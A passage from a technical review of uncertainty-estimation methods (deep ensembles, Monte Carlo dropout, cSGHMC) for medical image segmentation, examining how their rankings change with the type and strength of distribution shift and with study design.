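| Networks that agree | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00007 |
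| Networks that disagree | 0.04, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.099 |

Both averages are below 0.5, so both groups label the voxel as background and miss the tumour. Only the disagreeing networks give any warning, with an entropy close to the two-label maximum of 0.69. Averaging the agreeing networks doesn't help, because all three confidently make the same mistake.

Researchers commonly credit the success of deep ensembles to their networks reaching different valleys of the training loss, according to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024). Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on small everyday photographs, then compared networks from different random starts with networks sampled around one solution, including by dropout. At similar accuracy, the networks from different starts disagreed more. The researchers also tested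 the networks on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the training classes. A measure of how far the predicted probabilities differed was 0.384 for separate starts and between 0.034 and 0.155 for several ways of staying near one solution. The gap was larger on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

This is good evidence that separate starts give more varied predictions, at least for photographs. It is less clear whether cSGHMC does as well. Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of two samples from different cycles and found that the error spiked partway between them, which showed that the samples lie in different valleys. But when Fort and colleagues ran the published code for the cyclical method, its predictions were less varied than a deep ensemble's on both image collections they tried. They suggest that the cycles stay too similar because they share one random start.

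Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on heart MRI. Their networks from three cycles were more varied than an ensemble of 15, and dropout gave less variety than either. They measured variety only on voxels that the averaged prediction got wrong, which makes sense for segmentation because nearly all networks label the background the same way. Javanbakhat and colleagues also found that cSGHMC's networks were less correlated than those in their ensemble.

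Some of that variety may come from lower accuracy. Two weak networks often disagree because they make many unrelated mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divide disagreement by the error rate. Javanbakhat and colleagues don't make this correction, and their cSGHMC had a lower Dice score than the ensemble on ordinary scans from all three datasets (0.87 against 0.89 for the hippocampus, 0.83 against 0.88 for abdominal organs, and 0.91 against 0.93 for kidneys). The training settings also differed. The hippocampus ensemble used a fixed learning rate of 0.00001, and Fort and colleagues found that the random order of the training images adds less variety when the learning rate is low.

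### Disagreement and confidence in the BraTS-GoAT study

The BraTS-GoAT study compares a single network with an ensemble under controlled image changes. BraTS-GoAT is a competition to segment brain tumours of different types, with 1,351 labelled training cases of four MRI sequences each. The researchers set aside 271 cases and trained three nnU-Nets on the rest from different random seeds. They did not use cross-validation networks for this comparison because four of the five would have been trained on any given labelled case.

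They altered all four sequences inside the brain, before the software standardised them, and left the reference outlines unchanged. They used four kinds of change:

- Gaussian noise of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times the standard deviation of the brain's brightness
- a bias field with a peak of 30%, 50% and 80%
- Gaussian blur with a width of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 voxels
- gamma of 0.8 and 1.25

On clean scans, the ensemble's Dice score was only 0.003 to 0.007 higher than the single network's, depending on the tumour region, and its calibration error was only about 0.01 lower. Noise and gamma changes hardly affected either model's Dice score. Under the severe bias field, the single network's average Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its mean uncertainty rose by only about 5%.

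The rises in disagreement, 23% under this bias field and 31% under severe blur, exaggerate the contrast with the single network's 5% because the study measures disagreement by variance, a squared quantity. A 31% rise in variance means that the typical distance between the networks' outputs grew by about 14%, and a 23% rise means about 11%. Both are still more than twice the single network's 5%. The shift was also mild, lowering Dice by less than 0.02, so the study gives little information about large failures. For each setting, the researchers drew one random pattern and used it on every case, so another bias field of the same strength could give a different result. They don't report how many altered scans an alarm based on disagreement would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise.

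The competition also scored their segmentations on about 450 cases from outside the training set:

| Region | Held-out training cases, Dice | Competition cases, Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| Tumour core | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.869 | 0.782 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the results on training cases come from single networks and the competition results come from the average of five cross-validation networks. Averaging the networks should raise the score, but for the competition the researchers also stopped averaging predictions over mirrored copies of the scan, which should lower it. Most outlines were good, with a median boundary error (the distance within which 95% of the boundary points lie) of about 2 mm or less, but a few very bad cases raised the mean to between 17 and 40 mm.

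The networks missed an average of 1.6 to 2.5 lesions per case, depending on the region, and added 0.3 to 1.1 false ones. Ideally, disagreement would flag the missed lesions. The researchers couldn't check whether it did from the competition's output, so the external scores are evidence only about accuracy.

### Shared shortcuts

All the networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same scans and labels, so an accidental pattern that helps one of them lower its loss will probably help the others too. For example, the pneumothorax classifier described earlier had largely learned to detect chest drains. Five such classifiers, trained from different initial weights, could all report a pneumothorax with high confidence in an X-ray that shows a drain and a healthy lung. The variance and entropy of their predictions would both be near zero.

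This would explain why a deep ensemble can stay confident on shifted scans, but the evidence is indirect. Pérez-García and colleagues, who tested the pneumothorax classifier, showed that a network can learn a shortcut but did not test whether separately trained networks learn the same one. The high correlation between ensemble members in the comparison by Javanbakhat and colleagues fits this explanation, but would also occur if the networks made similar, well-founded predictions. A direct test would run each network separately on the edited X-rays and count how often they fail on the same images.

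### The dropout rate

In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer chooses the share of units to switch off, and this choice largely sets the spread of the outputs. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) demonstrate this in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* with a network so simple that they can solve it exactly. It adds up K weights, switches each off with probability p, and learns to output the average ȳ of n training values. After training, the variance of its output is

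$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(K - Kp + p)^2}$$

With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.050 for a dropout rate of p = 0.2 and 0.199 for p = 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training values, n, so a network trained on a million values would have the same spread as one trained on ten, even though a million values determine the average far more precisely. Verdoja and Kyrki measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 for the two rates. Making the training values much more scattered raised these only to 0.076 and 0.249, a small effect compared with changing the dropout rate.

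The simple network receives no image, so the formula can't show how the spread changes between a familiar scan and a shifted one. The spread does change in a real network, and Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal found that dropout entropy tracked errors well under gamma changes. The formula shows that the size of the spread means little on its own. *Rate-In* (2024) adds that a single dropout rate may be too low to reveal the uncertainty of some images while adding needless noise to others.

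Raising the dropout rate also lowers accuracy. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), even a rate of 0.1 performed badly on a large collection of photographs. Javanbakhat and colleagues found that higher rates made the 20 outputs more varied, but on abdominal CT the Dice score fell from 0.872 at a rate of 0.01 to 0.811 at 0.1. At test time they used 0.2 for the hippocampus scans and 0.05 for the abdominal and kidney scans. Their blur and rotation tests therefore used four times the dropout rate of their modality and missing-block tests. If dropout gives more warning under blur than under a change of modality, the higher rate could be part of the reason.

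### Training for invariance

Augmentation teaches a network to give the same output for altered copies of an image. If a network trained on blurred scans is tested on a blurred scan, the outline it draws should change little and its entropy should stay low. This is desirable as long as the outline is correct, but the network may become equally insensitive to changes that do harm its accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues found indirect evidence that augmentation reduces variety. When they added more noise during sampling, the weights of their networks spread further apart. This made the predictions noticeably more varied without augmentation, but had less effect with it.

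The glioma study tested invariance more directly by training a version of the network to keep its tumour outline stable when features are replaced. The method's failure score is the change in that outline after replacement. The training brought no consistent gain in accuracy and made the method worse at detecting failed segmentations, though the paper gives no figure for the decline. For networks trained on one of the two datasets, the result comes from a single training run.

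The weaker failure detection is almost a consequence of the design, because the training penalises the same changes in the outline that the score measures. The study shows that a developer can lose a useful warning sign without gaining accuracy, but it doesn't show that ordinary augmentation with blur or noise makes entropy less useful. A more conventional augmentation, which varies the style of the training images, improved accuracy when the researchers trained on BraTS and tested on UTSW, a collection from a Texas medical centre.

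The same study compares three warning signals from networks without this training. It counts the worst fifth of segmentations in each test as failures and reports each signal's AUROC for detecting them.

| Training data → test data | Entropy, one network | Disagreement, three networks | Feature replacement, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS → BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| BraTS → UTSW | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.893 |
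| UTSW → UTSW | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| UTSW → BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.842 |

When the test data came from the other collection, entropy's scores fell by 0.064 and 0.145, while disagreement's fell by 0.031 and 0.044. Entropy was the best of the three for networks trained and tested on UTSW and the worst in every other row, so an evaluation using only UTSW would have favoured the signal that deteriorated most under shift. The 95% intervals are wide, especially for tests on BraTS, where the interval for entropy in the last row runs from 0.62 to 0.88. Averaging the ranks from entropy and feature replacement gave the best mean result, 0.891, which suggests the two detect partly different failures.

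### Confidence far from the training data

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks are almost always very confident about inputs far from anything in training. Multiply all the numbers in an image by a growing factor t. Beyond some value of t, no unit switches between zero and positive any more, so the raw outputs follow straight lines:

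$$z(tx) = t\,Vx + a$$

Here V and a are constants. Unless the lines for the two highest outputs are parallel, the gap between them keeps growing as inputs move away from the training data. With two labels, a gap of 2 means a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. Entropy therefore approaches zero on the inputs least like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output class designed for this purpose prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%.

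An ensemble may do better than one network if its members become confident about different labels. But the proof that a network can be confident without good reason concerns inputs of unlimited size, and a scan's brightness has a limited range, especially after standardisation. The proof does not show that the same mechanism made a particular network confident about a blurred scan.

### The mechanisms applied to blur, missing blocks and MRI

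The next table applies the four mechanisms to three of the tests. The entries are predictions that follow from the mechanisms, not measured results.

| Mechanism | Blurred scan | Missing block | CT network on MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shortcuts | All networks depend on sharp edges and misplace the same boundary | All networks label the block as background | All networks depend on CT contrast and miss the same organs |
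| Dropout rate | A higher rate raises entropy, but on sharp scans too | At a low rate, every run labels the block the same way | At a low rate, every run misses the same organs |
| Training for invariance | Training on blur keeps entropy low, which is right only if the outline is still correct | Training on blanked patches can lead to confident guesses about hidden tissue | Mild contrast changes in training do not prepare the network for reversed contrast |
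| Confidence far from training data | Unlikely, because blur brings brightness values closer together | Depends on whether zero was an unusual value in training | Possible if scaling leaves the MRI values outside the CT range |

If a deep ensemble stays confident on blurred scans, its members may have learned the same shortcuts, become insensitive to blur after seeing so much of it in training, or both. To find out, a tester can train a second ensemble without blur and run both on the same blurred scans. If disagreement among members rises only in the second ensemble, blur augmentation was suppressing it in the first. If disagreement stays low in both, shared shortcuts are a more likely cause.

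For dropout, the simplest check is to repeat the test at two or three dropout rates. If entropy rises equally on wrong and correct voxels, the higher rate has increased the spread of predictions without making errors easier to find. If a CT network misses every organ on MRI, its input brightness values need a separate check, because a scaling mistake would cause the same errors in every network in the ensemble.

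## How the type of shift changes which method ranks first

Javanbakhat and colleagues asked whether methods that sample several different solutions give more reliable uncertainty than methods that stay near one. Their results also suggest that the best method depends on the kind of shift. They report that Monte Carlo dropout gives high uncertainty under covariate shift but not under modality or corruption shift, that deep ensembles do the reverse, and that cSGHMC is the most consistent. If they are right, a tester who tries only one kind of shift could easily choose the wrong method.

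### Three shifts on three datasets

The researchers used a different public dataset for each kind of shift.

| Dataset | What the network outlines | Training, validation and test scans | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, MRI | front and back of the hippocampus | 210, 25, 25 | the 25 test scans, blurred at seven strengths (2 to 14 pixels) or rotated in steps of 10 degrees |
| AMOS, abdominal CT | 15 organs | 180, 10, 10 | an unstated number of MRI scans from other patients |
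| KiTS21, kidney CT | kidney, and tumour or cyst | 200, 40, 59 | the 59 test scans with zero-filled rectangles at random places |

For each dataset they trained U-Nets, a standard type of segmentation network, and took 20 outputs per scan from every method except the single network. The next table shows which method ranked first in each test. The entropy column covers only one strength of blur (6 pixels) and one of rotation (30 degrees).

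| Shift | Highest entropy | Best calibration | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | cSGHMC and dropout | dropout, at strengths above 8 pixels | fell for all, most for cSGHMC |
| Rotation | cSGHMC | cSGHMC, with dropout level on Brier score | fell for all, lowest for cSGHMC beyond 50 degrees |
| CT to MRI | none high; ensemble and cSGHMC slightly above the rest | ensemble, narrowly | fell for all |
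| Missing blocks | cSGHMC | cSGHMC, by a wide margin | highest for cSGHMC |

The paper shows the hippocampus results only in graphs. For the other two datasets, it gives exact calibration scores on the shifted scans (lower is better).

| Method | MRI: ECE | MRI: Brier | MRI: NLL | Blocks: ECE | Blocks: Brier | Blocks: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.064 | 0.137 | 0.72 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.19 |
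| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.57 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.14 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.056 | 0.127 | 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| cSGHMC | 0.059 | 0.129 | 0.58 | 0.0034 | 0.016 | 0.051 |

On ordinary CT scans, cSGHMC had the lowest calibration error, 0.0016, compared with 0.0023 for the ensemble and 0.0037 for the single network. That lead did not carry over to MRI. There, the errors of the three methods that average several outputs differed by at most 0.003, while the change from CT to MRI raised the error by more than 0.05.

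On scans with missing blocks, cSGHMC has a large lead, with a Brier score a quarter of the ensemble's. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and cSGHMC produced the most accurate outlines on these scans, so part of its lead reflects better accuracy. The researchers don't explain why the method with the lowest Dice score on intact kidney scans became the most accurate on damaged ones. They describe it as still well calibrated, although its calibration error was 24 times higher than on intact scans, where it was 0.00014. Values that small suggest that easy background voxels dominate the average.

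### The organ and the settings changed with the shift

The comparison can't show whether the type of shift decides which method ranks first, because the dataset changed whenever the type of shift did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropout leads the ensemble by 0.1 on blurred hippocampus scans and trails it by 0.1 on kidney scans with missing blocks. Either the shift or the dataset could explain the reversal. If the shift explains it, the ensemble should also lead on hippocampus scans with missing blocks, and dropout should lead on blurred kidney scans, but nobody tested those combinations.

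| Explanation | Blurred hippocampus | Kidney with blocks | Blurred kidney (untested) | Hippocampus with blocks (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shift decides | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The dataset decides | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Only the blur and rotation tests share a dataset. In both, cSGHMC gave high entropy and the ensemble gave low entropy. The ranking therefore changed little when the organ was held constant, but this is weak evidence against the researchers' claim because both tests count as covariate shift.

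The training settings also differed between datasets, which could have produced the reported pattern. Dropout gave its high entropy on the hippocampus, where its test-time rate was four times the rate for the other datasets. The ensemble gave its lowest entropy there, after training at a tenth of the learning rate used for the other two datasets, which may have made its members more alike. For the kidney scans, the researchers trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 but tested at 0.05, which may help explain why dropout gave even less entropy there than the single network.

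Changing the dropout rate can matter more than changing the method. On the MRI scans, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered dropout's calibration error by 0.004, from 0.062 to 0.058. The ensemble's lead over dropout was half that, 0.002. The researchers chose the dropout rates partly based on scores on test scans, so the comparison doesn't treat all the methods alike.

The evidence has other weaknesses:

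- The CT test set has only 10 scans, and the paper gives no error margins or results from repeated training.
- cSGHMC's lower accuracy on unaltered scans may explain some of its high entropy, because a less accurate network is often less certain about everything. The entropy histograms show shifted scans only, so they don't reveal how far its entropy rose.
- The researchers treat high entropy on shifted scans as a success and don't test whether it picks out the bad outlines.
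- The mismatch between noise in the text and blur in the figures could lead another group to repeat the wrong test.

The results do show that no method led every test. They don't show that the type of shift was the reason.

### What a crossed design would look like

In a crossed design, every method is tested under every shift on every dataset. Blur, rotation and missing blocks can each be applied to all three datasets, which makes nine combinations, and Javanbakhat and colleagues ran three of them. The other six would need no new training, because a tester could alter the test scans and run the existing networks on them. The shift from CT to MRI is harder to include because it needs a second labelled collection for each organ.

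A fuller version would also deal with the other weaknesses:

1. Use the same altered scans for every method.
2. Set the strength of each change by its effect, for example where the single network loses 0.05 and 0.15 of its Dice score. Otherwise, a mild blur and a severe rotation would differ in strength as well as in kind.
3. Tune every method by one rule, on validation scans from the training source.
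4. Train each method several times from different random starts.
5. Report accuracy, calibration and failure detection separately.

The analysis then splits each score y into parts, for method m, dataset d and shift s:

$$y_{mds} = \mu + a_m + b_d + c_s + (ab)_{md} + (ac)_{ms} + \varepsilon_{mds}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and a, b and c are the general effects of the method, the dataset and the shift. The term (ab) describes how much better or worse a method does on a particular dataset, and (ac) does the same for a particular shift. The remainder ε includes chance. A claim that the shift changes the ranking is a claim about (ac). If each shift has its own dataset, (ab) and (ac) always change together, so no statistical method can separate them.

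Repeated training takes the most compute. Five repeats of a 20-network ensemble would require 100 networks per dataset. Smaller ensembles would probably be enough, because Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit on a collection of small photographs. Five repeats of a five-network ensemble would require 25 networks, the number that Zenk and colleagues trained for each dataset in their benchmark.

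Datasets outside medicine also often have only one shift each. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) varies the strength of the shift but lists using one shift variable per dataset as one of its limitations.

### Comparisons that hold the dataset constant

Bungert and colleagues came close to a crossed design by testing nine confidence scores on four kinds of image. They applied artificial corruption to all four, and added acquisition shift, manifestation shift or both. The table shows three of the nine scores on three of the datasets. The figures are areas under the risk-coverage curve in percent, averaged over three training runs, and lower is better. "Learned confidence" is DeVries and Taylor's method of training the network to output its own confidence score.

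| Dataset and shift | Highest output probability | The same, with dropout | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, corruption | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-ray, acquisition | 23.1 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| Skin, corruption | 0.913 | 0.913 | 1.08 |
| Skin, acquisition | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Skin, manifestation | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.5 |
| Lung nodules, corruption | 8.18 | 7.13 | 9.41 |
| Lung nodules, manifestation | 12.1 | 11.5 | 20.2 |

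On skin photographs, learned confidence was second worst of the nine scores under corruption and acquisition shift but best under manifestation shift. The ranking changed within one dataset, so the organ can't explain it. But the same score came last under manifestation shift on lung nodules, so knowing the type of shift would not have told a tester whether to use it. Ranking first on skin photographs also has little practical value, since an average error of 45.5% is close to guessing between benign and malignant.

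Rankings also reversed within a single type of shift. Learned confidence beat every other score when the held-out skin photographs came from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but fell behind when they came from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse when the images were darkened and better when they were brightened. Bungert and colleagues describe these reversals without giving figures, so their size is unclear. Still, the reversals suggest that "acquisition shift" and "corruption" are too broad as categories to predict which method will rank first.

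Other parts of the ranking were more consistent. Across all 13 combinations of dataset and condition, including the unshifted ones, adding dropout to the highest output probability improved the result in eight, made no difference in four and made it worse in one. All four ties are on skin photographs, where the scores match to the last printed digit, so dropout probably had no effect on the network there.

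Learned confidence requires its own training, which may produce a better or worse classifier. The classifier also affects the risk-coverage curve, so some of the method's wins and losses may come from the classifier rather than its confidence scores.

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison on fetal ultrasound. Their main classifier recognises which of four standard views of the fetus an image shows. They tested whether this classifier's uncertainty detects unfamiliar images better than the uncertainty of classifiers trained to predict the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body mass index group. They trained 160 classifiers, one for each combination of eight uncertainty methods, four tasks and five random starts.

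Wong and colleagues then tested the same classifiers on two types of shift. In the first, the images showed the usual four views but came from another site or from African clinics with simpler scanners. The scanner classifier was best at detecting these images for nearly every uncertainty method. In the second type, the images showed different parts of the anatomy. The view classifier was clearly best on one collection of these images, but the scanner classifier was slightly better on the other. They think the scanner classifier did better there because some of the images came from different probes or protocols, so the test mixed the two types of shift.

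This is good evidence that the type of shift can change a ranking, although the ranking that changed was of the training tasks, not the uncertainty methods. The result makes sense because a network that has learned to tell scanners apart must be sensitive to image texture, while one that recognises views must be sensitive to anatomy.

### Mild and severe versions of one shift

A ranking can also change as a shift gets stronger. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 changes of style or weather to pictures of everyday objects, each at five strengths. It ranked more than 40 classifiers by how much accuracy each lost, not by uncertainty. Under a cartoon style, the order of the main architectures stayed the same at every strength. Under a painting style, one vision transformer did better than the others at low strength and worse at high strength.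 Models shared a rank when their margins of error overlapped, so these changes are unlikely to be noise.

The ranking of uncertainty methods can also change with the strength of the shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested a model that predicts ad clicks, replacing a growing share of its input categories with random ones. A deep ensemble had the best Brier score at most strengths, but dropout overtook it once they had replaced more than 60% of the categories. On the blurred hippocampus scans, dropout had the best calibration only at the stronger settings.

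Heart MRI gives a clearer medical example. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on ordinary cine scans, which show the heart beating, then tested them under three levels of shift. The mildest test used similar scans, the next used cine scans from the M&Ms hospitals, and the hardest used mapping scans, which measure physical properties of the tissue and have very different contrast. Dropout and the deep ensemble were equally good at detecting failed outlines of the heart muscle on the mildest test, but their results diverged as the tests got harder.

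| Test images | Dropout, AUROC | Deep ensemble, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cine scans | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Cine scans from other hospitals | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| Mapping scans | 0.708 | 0.894 |

A tester who used only the cine scans would have seen no reason to use an ensemble. The gap between methods is wide on the mapping set, although that set is small, with 112 images from eight healthy volunteers.

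### Evidence for a stable ranking

The comparison by Ovadia and colleagues is much larger than the hippocampus, abdomen and kidney study, and it supports the opposite conclusion. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, at five strengths to two photograph collections. They also tested shifted text and the advertising data. Deep ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and their advantage usually grew with the shift. To check that size alone didn't explain this, they doubled the width of the single network and the dropout network. The wider networks did no better under medium or strong shift.

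The photograph tests used a crossed design for the single network, dropout and the ensemble, testing all three on the same 16 distortions in both collections. However, all the distortions are artificial, and the main results pool them, which could hide a reversal in the ranking under one kind of distortion.

The exception was a set of handwritten digits, which the researchers rotated or moved sideways. The best method on these digits was stochastic variational inference, which learns an average and a spread for each weight. Either the data or the kind of shift could explain this result, since both differed from the other tests. The data seem the more likely cause, because the researchers found this method hard to train on larger problems, and it did badly on the advertising data at every strength of shift.

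Zenk and colleagues provide the strongest medical evidence that one method can stay on top. They compared ways of finding failed segmentations on six datasets:

| Dataset | What differs in the test set |
|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single slices | artificial rotation and scaling, bias field, spikes and ghosting |
| Brain tumour, full scans | far more low-grade tumours |
| Heart MRI | three scanner vendors absent from training |
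| Prostate MRI | other institutions |
| Covid-19 chest CT | other institutions |
| Kidney tumour CT | no deliberate shift |

The best method overall was an ensemble of five networks with the pairwise Dice score, which measures how closely the five outlines agree. Dropout with the pairwise Dice score was a close second. Both ranked similarly across the datasets, while the ranks of the other methods varied more. On the kidney and Covid-19 scans, the ensemble's area under the risk-coverage curve was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with average entropy. This means that the scans the ensemble accepted had Dice scores more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all possible thresholds.

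Each of these datasets has its own kind of shift, so Zenk and colleagues can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the organ either. This matters more when a ranking changes, because the organ, the shift or the settings could be the cause. If the ranking stays the same when all three change, none of them had a large effect on it, unless several effects happened to cancel out each time.

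The benchmark doesn't show how an ensemble would rank in the tests where Javanbakhat and colleagues found problems, because it has no blur, missing blocks or change from CT to MRI, and it doesn't include cSGHMC. The ensemble's result may also be due more to pairwise Dice than to ensembling, since dropout did nearly as well with the same score. In one kidney scan, all five networks outlined the same extra "kidney", so their agreement hid the error.

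The ranking also stayed the same under blur and a bias field in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*. Each raised disagreement among three networks more than it raised a single network's uncertainty.

*VIDS-Seg* (2026) reports that ensembles stayed overconfident even after recalibration when tested on heart ultrasound of infants, an age group outside the training distribution. The uncertainty maps from the paper's own method matched the errors better than an ensemble's did, on both familiar and unfamiliar patients. Because the paper was testing its own method against ensembles, there is reason to wait for an independent comparison.

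In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues predicted cardiovascular risk from ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. On images from the original source, an ensemble identified its own errors better than dropout did, with an AUROC of 0.751 against 0.593. On images from another hospital the ranking reversed, with the ensemble at 0.445 and dropout at 0.547. Dropout was also much better at recognising breast ultrasound as unfamiliar.

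This reversal is hard to interpret. The dropout method used one type of network and the ensemble used three others, so the comparison is partly between architectures. The two hospitals also defined high risk differently. The original labels recorded cardiovascular events, while the other hospital's labels recorded symptoms or severe narrowing of the artery. Finally, the second hospital supplied only 87 images, 20 of them low-risk. For a classifier that does no better than chance, the standard error of an AUC from 20 low-risk and 67 high-risk images is about

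$$\sqrt{\frac{20 + 67 + 1}{12 \times 20 \times 67}} \approx 0.07$$

Dropout's AUC for predicting risk there was 0.626 and the ensemble's was 0.467, but the margin of error on each figure is wide enough that chance could account for the difference.

### Rankings that change with the score

Some studies appear to disagree because they measure different things. Javanbakhat and colleagues rank methods by how much entropy they give on shifted scans, while Zenk and colleagues rank them by whether the worst outlines get the lowest confidence. An ensemble with an entropy of 0.02 on blurred scans it outlines well and 0.05 on those it outlines badly would look overconfident in the first test and perfect in the second, so both studies can be right about ensembles.

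The ranking can also change within one test, depending on the measure. On kidney scans with missing blocks, dropout had the lowest entropy of the four methods, which Javanbakhat and colleagues count as a failure, but it beat the single network on all three calibration measures.

The mapping scans in the heart study show how large this effect can be. The table adds PHiSeg, a network trained to produce several plausible outlines of an ambiguous image. The method in the last row is related to cSGHMC and samples from three learning-rate cycles. The Dice and failure detection scores are for the heart muscle.

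| Method | Dice | ECE | NLL | Failure detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.639 | 0.297 | 0.76 | 0.370 |
| PHiSeg | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.28 | 0.436 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.725 | 0.228 | 0.42 | 0.708 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.703 | 0.207 | 0.29 | 0.894 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, three cycles | 0.762 | 0.198 | 0.25 | 0.892 |

PHiSeg has by far the lowest calibration error, but it is worse than chance at finding failed outlines. Someone who chose a method by calibration error would pick one that tends to be more confident in its failures than in its successes. Dropout has a higher Dice score than the ensemble but is much worse at finding failures. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is at or near the top in every column. This agrees with the favourable results for cSGHMC, although Zhao and colleagues developed this version themselves.

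Zenk and colleagues found that the ranking also depends on how voxel uncertainties are combined into one score per scan. With the same networks, the best way to combine them varied by dataset, and averaging over the whole scan was usually among the worst. A trained combiner helped on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, possibly because it had so few training examples. Measuring risk by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice hardly changed the overall ranking, so the choice of accuracy measure seems to matter less than how the uncertainty is combined, at least in this benchmark.

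The best method also depends on what the score is used for. In the fetal ultrasound study, the scanner classifier was best at detecting images from another site, but uncertainty from the view classifier was generally better for deciding which predictions to withhold. A hospital could reasonably use the scanner classifier to detect changes in its images, but should use the view classifier's uncertainty to decide which cases to refer to a doctor.

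### Rankings that change by chance

Rankings exaggerate small differences. Suppose four methods are equally good, so that chance alone decides which comes first in each test. The probability that the same one wins three independent tests is

$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

If neither the shift nor anything else affected the methods differently, the winner would still change in 15 comparisons out of 16. Different winners on three tests are therefore evidence of an interaction between method and shift only if the gaps are larger than chance would produce. The wide gap with missing blocks may be large enough, but the gap of 0.002 between the ensemble and dropout on MRI is too small to rank them with any confidence.

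Testers can estimate how much of a ranking is luck by resampling. They draw scans at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a set of the original size, then rank the methods on it. Zenk and colleagues repeated this 500 times for each of five training splits. If a method comes first in 480 of 500 rounds, its lead doesn't depend on a few unusual scans, but if the top method comes first in only 200, the test set is too small to show which method is best. Scans from the same patient should be drawn together because they are not independent.

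Resampling the scans accounts for only one source of chance. A network retrained from another random start may give different results on the same scans, so the tester also needs to train each method several times. To test a claim that the type of shift matters, the tester calculates how much the gap between two methods changes between shifts, and repeats this for each resample. If dropout leads the ensemble by 0.03 under blur and trails it by 0.01 under rotation on the same scans, the change is 0.04. The claim is supported only if that change stays clearly above zero across both resampled scans and repeated training.
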